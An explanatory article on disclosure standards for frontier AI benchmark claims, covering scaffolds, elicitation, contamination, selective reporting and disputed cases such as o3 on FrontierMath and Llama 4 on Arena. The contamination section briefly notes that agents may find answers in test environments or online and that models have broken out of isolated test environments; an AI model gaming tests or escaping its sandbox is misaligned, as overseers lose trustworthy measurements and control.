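# Disclosure Standards for Frontier AI Benchmark Claims

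## What a benchmark score depends on

Disclosure standards for AI benchmark claims list the facts that a developer should publish along with a test score. They mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most of these are large language models (LLMs), which produce text and computer code in response to written instructions. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually announce a new model with a table of scores. Customers, investors and regulators use these tables to choose between models and to judge how fast the technology is advancing. Researchers and government institutes have proposed disclosure standards because the same score can mean very different things, depending on how the developer obtained it.

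A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The items may be multiple-choice questions or whole jobs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes one widely used example, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of problem reports from popular Python software projects. A model passes an item if its repair makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. The score is the share of items passed.

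A benchmark score depends on the software used to test the model as well as on the model itself. The harness is the software that presents the items to the model and scores its answers. The scaffold is the code around the model that gives it tools and memory and lets it take repeated steps during a task. When the task is to fix software, for instance, the scaffold lets the model open files, run a command, get back the error message and try again. A model that works this way is called an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out that usage of these terms is unsettled, and many researchers write "harness" when they mean the scaffold.

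Elicitation is everything testers do to draw out a model's performance through their choice of prompt, scaffold, tools, number of attempts and computing budget. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that poor elicitation can lead testers to badly misestimate what a model can do, most obviously by missing abilities that the model does not display under default settings. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union cooperate on testing methods.

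Developers publish their scores in a model report, the document that accompanies a new model, also called a model card or system card. Scores are first-party results if the model's developer produced them and third-party results if someone else did.

### An invented claim

Suppose a company launches Model A with the line "Model A scores 62%, Model B 58%", where Model B is a competitor's. Most readers would take this to mean that Model A is better at whatever the benchmark tests. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists at least five things that jointly produce a score: the system under test, the harness, the elicitation budget, the items sampled and the state of contamination. The company's claim identifies the systems only loosely and omits the other factors.

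"Model A" could mean the model that customers can buy, an earlier snapshot of it, or a variant without safeguards. Safeguards can affect the score considerably, because a model earns no marks for a question it refuses. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state which versions they ran, which safeguards were active and whether any version was identical to the released one. Even an exact version name may not be enough. The International Network notes that different providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for example because one of them stores the model's numbers at lower precision to reduce computation. The company may have tested Model B itself, or it may have copied the 58% from the competitor's report, where the settings were different.

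The reader also cannot tell what either model saw in training. Contamination occurs when a model gets information about the answers, in training or during the test, other than by using the ability that the benchmark tests. Angulo and colleagues compare it to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other by having seen the answer key beforehand. The training data may contain the test items themselves, the documents used to write them, or news of an event that an item asks the model to predict. It may also contain so many items of the same pattern that the model can follow the template without reasoning. During the test, an agent may find the answers on the web or in files that the testers left in its working environment.

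The usual defence is a held-out set, test items that their owner keeps from the public and from the developers of the models tested. Angulo and colleagues argue that this only stops the items themselves from leaking. Their example is a private set of questions on clinical genomics, written from published case reports. Nobody has leaked a question, but the reports are in ordinary web data, so a model can recall the answers from there. Outsiders often cannot tell whether this has happened when developers do not open up their training data, so Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as an honest entry in a disclosure.

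A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets and how much reasoning effort it uses. A model's outputs vary from run to run, so testers often give it several attempts at each item. Some count only the first attempt. Others count an item as solved if any attempt succeeds, so the score rises with the number of attempts. Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, and higher effort generally improves answers but costs more. Model A's 62% could be the best of ten attempts at the highest effort, while Model B's 58% could come from a single attempt at the default.

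Changing the scaffold alone can shift a score by more than the four points between Model A and Model B. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, another test of software engineering, with a standardised scaffold called SEAL, and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. That difference of 9.5 points is more than twice the gap between Model A and Model B. With SEAL, the six leading models all scored within 4.9 points of one another. These figures come from a public leaderboard, not a controlled experiment, so other settings may have differed too. If one team measures Model A with its best scaffold and another team measures Model B with theirs, differences in scaffold quality confound the comparison. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) makes this point about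 published capability scores in general.

Readers may learn little from a scaffold's name unless the developer also explains which decisions the scaffold takes over from the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes levels of scaffolding. At one extreme, the software performs every critical step and the model fills in slots, which raises the average score and makes different models look alike. At the other extreme, the model has to do everything, including copying out and submitting its final records. This shows differences between models, but a weak model can fail on the copying after deciding everything else correctly. The paper concludes that a score without its scaffolding level "is not interpretable".

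Readers cannot tell from a benchmark's name which items the developer used or how it scored them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, trace the claim that OpenAI's GPT-5 "achieves 0.994 on MATH" to accuracy on the "advanced-math" part of MATH-500, one of several tests that share the MATH name. Developers sometimes also alter a test. According to McCaslin and colleagues, OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, that OpenAI had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but the scores are no longer comparable with those on the original. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) describes papers that report a result on part of a benchmark without saying so or without explaining how that part was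 chosen.

Finally, the reader sees only the results that the company chose to publish. It may have run Model A on twenty benchmarks and published the six on which it led. It may have tried a dozen prompts and kept the one with the highest score. Trying prompts is a normal part of elicitation, and the International Network accepts it if testers tune on one portion of the items, typically 70–80%, and compute the published score on a separate portion that they have not looked at. It warns that failing to do this is among the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also asks testers to record the settings they tried and discarded. The company published no such record with the 62%, so a reader cannot tell whether that score was typical or the highest of many.

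### What makes a claim interpretable

A benchmark claim is interpretable if a reader can tell what the developer measured and under what conditions, what else the developer tried, and whether another party would get the same number. A reader can't tell any of these things from the invented claim.

Repeating a test may not produce exactly the same score. A model's outputs vary even when testers set its randomness setting to zero, partly because of how providers process requests in batches. A repeat test should therefore land within a stated margin of error of the original score. If the developer doesn't state a margin, outsiders don't know how large a difference would count as a failure to reproduce the score.

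Understanding a test also takes more than being able to rerun it. Reuel and colleagues use one measure for the settings needed to rerun a test and another for the wider documentation, such as the benchmark's goals, scoring rubric and known limitations. A developer can supply every setting and still leave the reader unsure what the score means. A model report can also be clear and thorough about a test that no outsider can repeat, because the developer used private items or an unreleased version of the model. The reader then has to rely on someone with access, and a disclosure standard has to provide for this.

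A benchmark claim can be clear and still make a poor comparison. If the company disclosed that Model A had ten attempts per item and Model B had one, readers would understand both scores and know not to rank the models by them. Zhang and colleagues would allow comparisons between agents only if testers use the same scaffold for every model, or vary the scaffold systematically and report how much of the difference it explains. Disclosure lets readers check whether a developer did either, but doesn't make the developer do so.

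A separate question is whether the benchmark measures anything worthwhile, which researchers call construct validity. Anthropic's engineers give two examples of how a test can go wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking item because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that, in their view, gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. An audit of Terminal-Bench, which tests technical work on a computer, showed that an agent could fail when an item did not specify where to save a file but the scoring program looked in one particular place. Disclosing every version, attempt and setting would not remove these faults, although publishing items and scoring rules gives other people a chance to find them. Sound items do not guarantee relevance either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that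 benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet all the criteria of their own standard even if the underlying test is highly flawed, as long as the report contains what an outside reviewer needs to discover the flaw.

### Why clinical trials are the comparison

Medicine has long dealt with a similar problem. The sponsor of a clinical trial is often the company that hopes to sell the treatment, and the investigators usually measure many outcomes, such as deaths, symptoms, blood pressure and side effects, each at several dates. This gives them plenty of choice in what to report. If a drug does nothing and they test twenty independent outcomes at the customary 5% threshold, the chance that at least one will appear to show an effect is about 64%. An AI developer with twenty benchmarks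 and a dozen prompts has much the same freedom and a similar stake in the result. The consequences in medicine have been serious. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years while patients ran a substantial cardiovascular risk.

The other reason is that medicine has had formal reporting rules since the 1990s, and researchers have since tested whether such rules work, sometimes in randomised trials. Anyone designing a standard for AI can therefore look at what happened after journals and regulators adopted comparable rules.

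Much of that research concerns outcome switching, which means reporting different outcomes from those planned without saying so. Readers can detect it using a trial register, a public, time-stamped database where investigators enter a trial's plan before the trial starts. Anyone can later compare the plan with the published paper. Registering a trial is one form of pre-registration, which means fixing and time-stamping a study's plan before the results are known. Social scientists also pre-register studies, and the International Network counts pre-registration as best practice for AI tests. In its version, the testers write, review and approve the planned experiments and a draft of the results report before they start work with the model.

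A reporting guideline lists the items that a finished study report must contain. CONSORT, the main guideline for randomised trials, dates from 1996 and was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items. Authors must give the trial's registration number and date, say where readers can find the full plan, and name the funders and their role in the design, analysis and reporting. They must also list the outcomes they specified in advance, and report and explain any important changes made after the trial began, including unplanned outcomes. The statement opens with a quotation from the statistician Douglas Altman, who held that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done". Readers of the invented claim about Model A would have to infer nearly all of what was done.

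The comparison with drug trials has limits because a benchmark run is cheaper and easier to repeat than a trial, which needs patients and often years of follow-up. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* puts the cost of some agent tests at thousands of dollars per model, but an outside group may still be able to repeat a benchmark run, while few could repeat a drug trial. The lower cost also makes it easier for a developer to run a test privately many times, choose among the results, and then file a plan. A time stamp on the plan therefore probably proves less for a benchmark than for a trial that has not yet recruited patients.

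There is also less time to correct a benchmark claim than a medical one. A drug stays on the market for years or decades, so a correction that takes two years can still protect patients. Developers replace their models within months, and the tests lose their usefulness almost as fast. Anthropic notes that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to more than 80% in a single year. An audit at the pace of medical research would often finish after most people had stopped using the model.

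The third difference is that test items can leak. Publishing a benchmark's items can spoil it for every model trained afterwards, whereas a trial's investigators can publish their full plan without spoiling the trial, because knowing the plan does not make a patient's tumour shrink. For details too sensitive to print, McCaslin and colleagues propose an attestation, in which the developer shows the material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and the model report includes that body's statement about what it saw.

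## Disputed benchmark claims and what each report left out

When outsiders repeated benchmark tests or looked into how leading AI developers had run them, they found several cases where what the developer measured differed from what readers took the claim to mean. The developer had used a different model version, metric or set of test items than readers assumed, or had chosen which results to show. The best-known dispute, over OpenAI's o3, involved more than one of these differences.

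Cases like these can show that an omission misled people, but not how often omissions mislead, because a claim is disputed only if someone has the means and the motive to check it. Epoch AI could test o3 because it had the benchmark's problems, and OpenAI's staff had good reason to scrutinize a chart from their competitor xAI. Outsiders can't check a score that a developer reports on its own private test. The known disputes therefore leave out an unknown number of misleading claims, as well as all the sound ones.

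### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write them. Epoch AI used only new, unpublished problems to guard against contamination (Fortune, 2025). On 20 December, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and announced that it had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

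OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI first acknowledged this on the day of the o3 announcement, in a footnote to the fifth update of its paper. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then drew attention to the funding and reported that contributing mathematicians had not known about it. According to the post, most of them believed that the problems would stay fully private and that only Epoch AI would run the test.

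Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a planned held-out set of 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor, which it requested before the November launch but received only ahead of the o3 announcement. Epoch AI also conceded that its agreement had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

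Access to the answers does not prove that OpenAI trained o3 on them. The Decoder reports a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not, and nobody has produced evidence that it broke the agreement. But a developer can also use the answers to choose among versions or settings of a model. The LessWrong post passed on a second-hand report that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which could include such choices. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately but wrote that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested o3 on the held-out set, which it was still finalising in January 2025. When OpenAI announced the 25.2%, outsiders had no independent check on the score, and most did not know that they needed one.

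OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI published its own result for the released model, about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Chance in the selection of problems is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between this result and OpenAI's. If OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290, the standard errors are about 3 and 2 points, and the gap is roughly four times the standard error of the difference.

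Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or allowed more test-time compute (the computing a model does while it works on an answer), or the two problem sets may have differed in difficulty. The 180 problems came from the November 2024 version of the benchmark and the 290 from the February 2025 version. Epoch AI could not confirm any of these reasons because it had no part in OpenAI's runs.

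OpenAI had given one hint in December, when its research chief, Mark Chen, said the company got over 25% internally "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Candid.Technology. Listeners could infer that the computing budget was large, but not how large it was or whether customers would ever have it.

The model had also changed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3, which was tuned for chat and other products, was a different model from the one shown in December and did not offer the December computing budget. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a set of visual reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI, had tested both. On the first version of the puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, the December model scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with the limits lifted. The released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at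 medium. Training probably contributed to the difference, since OpenAI told ARC Prize that the December model had trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the released model had not trained on it directly.

The 25.2% was probably a fair account of what an internal system could do with a very large computing budget. Readers took it for the score of a product called o3. OpenAI could have prevented that by stating the model version, scaffold, computing budget and set of problems. It could also have disclosed that it owned the test. Without these facts, people outside OpenAI still can't tell how much each possible cause contributed to the 15-point gap.

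The benchmark also contained errors, which OpenAI could have disclosed in 2024 only if it had found them before Epoch AI did. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems and released a second version in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Both o3 scores come from the uncorrected problems.

### The Llama 4 that Meta ranked and the one it released

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each opponent. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

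Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Meta said in its announcement that Maverick had an excellent ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the version that earned it was not the one people could download.

Meta had partly disclosed the substitution by using the word "experimental" in both the announcement and the model's name on the leaderboard. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena did not forbid customised versions, but that Meta nowhere said the result did not apply to the freely available model. Even the programmer Simon Willison, who follows model releases closely, first reported the second place as Maverick's and then added a correction. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, he explained that he had overlooked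 the phrase about the experimental version.

After questions from users, the Arena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the downloadable model to its leaderboard. It wrote, in a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the version originally ranked was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to AINews, the downloadable Maverick ranked below several older competitors, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Meta replied that it experimented with many variants, that the customized version was optimised for chat, and that it looked forward to seeing what developers would do with the open model. In that reply, Meta did not explain why its announcement had paired one model's score with another model's price.

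Meta also denied that it had artificially boosted its scores. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the Financial Times as he was leaving the company that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's summary, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was on poor terms with Meta by then, but the Arena episode is consistent with his account. If he is right, no single model produced all the scores in Meta's table, and a reader could not have discovered this by checking any one score.

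### Publishing the best of 27 variants

A developer can also mislead readers with a true score for the right model if it chose that score from many. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used data on the Arena's contests to show that some companies had tested many variants there under anonymous names. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 from Meta, all shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 including the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The companies did not have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

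It is possible to work out how much a company gains from this when the variants are no better than one another. Suppose it submits 27 equally good models. Their scores will still differ, because each depends on which users happened to vote and what they asked. Assume that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A single score then has a probability Φ(x) of being less than x standard deviations above the true value, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability that all 27 scores are below that level is Φ(x) multiplied by itself 27 times, and the mean of the highest score works out as follows:

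E[highest score] = true score + σ ∫ x · 27 φ(x) Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ true score + 2.0σ

On average, the company's best score will be two standard deviations too high. The excess is about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 variants and about 0.6 with 2, so most of it comes from the first few variants.

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, to the Arena twice without telling the organisers that the two copies were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error σ is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points too high.

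Arena objected that the intervals of the two copies overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the highest of many scores is exploiting that noise. Arena's objection to the size of the effect was better. Its own analysis put the gain at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, since more votes make each score more precise. Scaled to 27 variants, the gain would be about 10 points. Arena also rejected a simulation in which Singh and colleagues obtained a gain of around 100 points from 10 variants, because the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores themselves. The paper is inconsistent on this point, as it gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants elsewhere. A range of 10 to 22 points for equally good variants seems more believable, and that could still move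 a model up several places on the leaderboard.

The excess also shrinks after publication if the Arena keeps collecting votes for the chosen model. New votes carry no selection bias, so the bias has halved once there are as many new votes as old ones. Arena promised to label a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. This would help people who consult the leaderboard later, but it does less for those who read a launch announcement, because developers quote the score when the bias is largest.

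In practice, variants differ in quality, and trying several is a sensible way to find the best one, as Arena argued. Singh and colleagues also compared two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models scoring between them. Some of that difference was probably real, but an outsider who sees only the 1097 cannot tell how much of it came from a better model and how much from luck. Singh and colleagues propose publishing every score, with no option to withdraw one, and limiting each company to a set number of private variants, for example three at a time.

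The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as it had capacity for. It also stressed that it published scores only for models that their developers release. Willison found this reply disappointing because it did not address the main problem, which is that a company can test dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the winner. The leaderboard did not show how many variants had been tested for each score.

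No one can say how much selection contributed to Meta's score of 1417, because Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of the 27 private variants. The customisation for chat may have contributed far more than selection.

A tester can inflate a score by leaving out unfinished runs. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 at its high reasoning setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Published alone, the 82% would have looked close to the December result. ARC Prize kept it off the leaderboard, explaining that the puzzles the model finished first tended to be the easy ones. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have given a score of about 30%.

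### Scores that count different things

In February 2025, xAI launched its Grok 3 models with a chart that showed Grok 3 ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The chart included a majority-vote score for Grok 3, in which the model answers each question 64 times and the tester marks only the most common answer, but it showed only the score from single attempts for o3-mini-high. Majority voting generally raises a score, so the bars were not comparable.

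OpenAI employees soon pointed this out. On single attempts, the Grok 3 models scored below o3-mini-high. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared OpenAI's own models with one another. The order of the models in xAI's chart depended on comparing scores from two different metrics, though xAI had not invented a number or tested the wrong model.

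A change of metric can also hide an improvement, as it did in OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3. In one of the report's safety tests, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a model must troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor, o1. Equal scores are reassuring on this test because it measures knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

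Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, traced the tie between o3 and o1 to the answer format. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct statement and gets no credit for a partly correct set. With four statements, a model that marks each one true or false at random has a 1 in 16 chance of getting the whole set right, compared with 1 in 4 when it picks one answer from four. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

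Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. But the nine-point difference under SecureBio's format comes from testing both models on equal terms, and it shows an advance in virology troubleshooting that readers of OpenAI's report would not have suspected.

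OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report had come out. But the report did not explain how the format might affect the result, although it did give such an explanation for its altered version of ProtocolQA. Naming the format was not enough, because few readers know how the formats differ in difficulty, so this case calls for a different remedy from the Llama 4 case.

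Later reports have been able to follow SecureBio's recommendation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) specifies the harder format, which has four to ten statements per question, and says that only an exact match counts. It also says that the developers left out 172 of the 279 questions because they require images, and warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the full test.

### The changing scores of GPT-6 Astra

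OpenAI announced its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 in a blog post that it published, took down and then republished. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared copies of the post that an internet archive saved that afternoon. Several scores had changed between the first version and the one most people saw, and some had changed again by the next day. In the table, GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's previous model, and Claude Fable 5.1 is an Anthropic model.

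| Score | First version | Republished version | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Astra, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% (under review) |

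The mathematics scores changed by only a few problems. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, has had 43 problems since the correction in June, and Epoch AI keeps 41 of them private. The percentages in the post match whole numbers of problems out of 41. Astra had solved 40, while the figure for Fable went from 36 to 32 and then to 34, so Astra's lead doubled from four problems to eight for part of a day. A score of 83% on 41 problems has a standard error of about 6 points, and the post would have been easier to interpret if it had given the number of problems.

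OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the scaffold and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of what users would get. Such noise could well account for the mathematics scores, but it is a weaker explanation for a hallucination rate that halved and then returned to its first value. Outsiders had little information about that rate because it came from an internal test. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card contained "barely any details" about the test, not even the number of items.

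Some of the changes did not favour Astra. OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, by 1 to 2 points. It also doubled the score of its own older model on ExploitBench, which tests hacking skills, then considered reversing this because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. It is hard to see a marketing motive for that change. The o3 announcement had raised the same issue almost two years earlier, when OpenAI quoted a score that depended on computing power the released product didn't offer.

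A larger difference concerned ARC-AGI-3, a later version of ARC Prize's test. The blog post gave Astra 99.99%. ARC Prize had independently measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness, but only 63% with its standard one. OpenAI did warn readers that its scores were "the maximum at any effort" and added footnotes on individual tests, so this was a better disclosure than the one for o3. But the republished post did not identify which figures had changed, and readers would not have known of the changes without the archive's copies. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal because the model version and test settings often shift in the last days before a launch. He would like it to be the norm for companies to report what has changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score.

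## Experiments on how training data changes a score

Readers could account for the December version of o3 having trained on the ARC-AGI-1 dataset only because OpenAI told ARC Prize about it. When a developer keeps its training data private, outsiders can't check directly whether a model has trained on a test. Most of the evidence on how much such training raises scores comes from researchers who train smaller models on data they control, or who change a test's questions and measure how far scores fall.

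### Five routes from the answers to the model

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by when the answer information reaches the model and what that information is about. Direct contamination means the training data contain the test items, including translated or paraphrased versions. For example, a developer may collect web pages for training that include a public benchmark and its answer key.

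In derivative contamination, the training data contain the documents used to write the test questions, such as the published case reports used for the private clinical genomics questions. Law and cybersecurity have the same problem, because someone usually has to document an answer publicly before a test writer can use it. In temporal contamination, the training data contain an outcome that became known after the evidence in the question. For example, a question might present old evidence and ask which gene causes a disease. If the training data extend past the date when the cause was discovered, the model can recall the gene without using the evidence, even if the question is new.

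In distributional contamination, the test items are new, but the training data contain so many similar ones that the model can follow a template. The last kind, acquired contamination, happens during the test. An agent that has to repair a program may find the correct repair in the project's version history or the benchmark's answers on the web. Cutting off the internet does not guarantee that a run is uncontaminated, because models have broken out of isolated test environments.

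As the genomics example shows, a held-out set prevents only direct contamination. Keeping test items private also does not remove news of a discovery or thousands of similar word problems from the training data, or stop an agent from finding answers it can access during the test.

Even direct contamination is still possible if the held-out items reach the developer. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that testers of a commercial model must send every question to the provider, which may log it. A developer may also have the items from the start, as OpenAI did with most of the FrontierMath problems.

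Students prepare for exams with past papers, so it is debatable whether a model's practice on similar problems should count as contamination. Angulo and colleagues argue that exposure is contamination only if it lets the model reach the score by some means other than the ability the developer claims. A developer that has trained a model on thousands of word problems of one kind can fairly say that the model solves such problems, but not that it reasons well about arithmetic in general.

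### Training on copies and near-copies

The standard way to look for direct contamination is an overlap check. A program splits each test item into short runs of consecutive words, called n-grams, and searches for these in the training data. If enough of an item's n-grams are found, the program flags the item. The developer can then remove the matching documents before training or report a second score that excludes the flagged items.

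In 2023, Yang and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on rephrased test items. Angulo and colleagues report that such items get past n-gram filters. They also report that training on the items raised the model's performance to the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026) searched the publicly available training data of the model Olmo for near-copies of test items, which have the same content but different wording. They found matches for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.

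They then gave models further training on near-copies of some benchmark items and tested the models on other items from the same benchmark. Accuracy on these held-out items rose by up to 22 percentage points, and by 10 to 11 points when the near-copies were about as common as in real training data. The gain varied between benchmarks, and most of it did not carry over to other benchmarks that test similar skills. Training on items that resembled the test items but did not match their content produced no such gain. This is direct evidence that a score on unleaked items can rise for reasons that have little to do with general ability.

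In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Up to about 10 copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell back to those of uncontaminated models, which were practically zero.

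These models had memorised the solutions, but the experiment is less informative about frontier models. The largest model had only 344 million parameters and trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, or word fragments. One copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of that model's training data, far more than a developer is likely to include by accident. The uncontaminated models were also too weak to solve the problems, so a small gain in real mathematical skill might not have shown up in the scores. This may be one reason why Spiesberger and colleagues found gains on new items when Schaeffer and colleagues did not, though the kind of training also differed.

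The same contamination can affect two scores very differently, so a leaked test can change the ranking of models as well as raise all their scores. Schaeffer and colleagues found that raising the model's randomness setting from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. Further training on fresh text also reduced the effect of contamination. Angulo and colleagues cite a machine translation experiment in which contamination inflated the scores of a model with 8 billion parameters about 2.5 times as much as those of a model with 1 billion.

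### Changing the questions

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model on clean data, but they can test it on new questions. In 2024, researchers wrote GSM1k, a set of new problems to match those in GSM8K, a public test of school arithmetic. If a model does much worse on the new problems, it has probably trained on the public ones or on close copies. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar et al., 2025) cites GSM1k as evidence of contamination in a wide range of model families.

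GSM-Symbolic, from the same year, altered the problems themselves. According to a summary by Angulo and colleagues, models with high scores often failed when the researchers changed the names or numbers, or added a clause irrelevant to the answer. Changing a name should make no difference to someone who understands the problem. Adding an irrelevant clause is a less clear test, since it could distract a person who had never seen the original.

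Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, applied the method to MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They took 100 questions from six subjects and had GPT-4o write a paraphrase of each, plus a version that described the key terms indirectly instead of naming them. They then tested six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B. On the law questions, the models' average accuracy fell from 63.5% to 43.7% with the indirect wording.

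That number is weak evidence of contamination. The percentages fit a sample of only 16 law questions, which would give 96 answers from the six models, with 61 correct before the rewording and 42 after. Describing a legal term without naming it may also make a question harder for anyone. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, did not lose accuracy on them across the six subjects, while Llama and Qwen each lost 14.6 points.

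The paper also gives two different averages for the drop over all subjects, 7.0 points when it groups the results by model and 11.5 when it groups them by subject, although both should summarise the same answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual form of memorisation, but a fault in how their software extracted the model's answers seems at least as likely.

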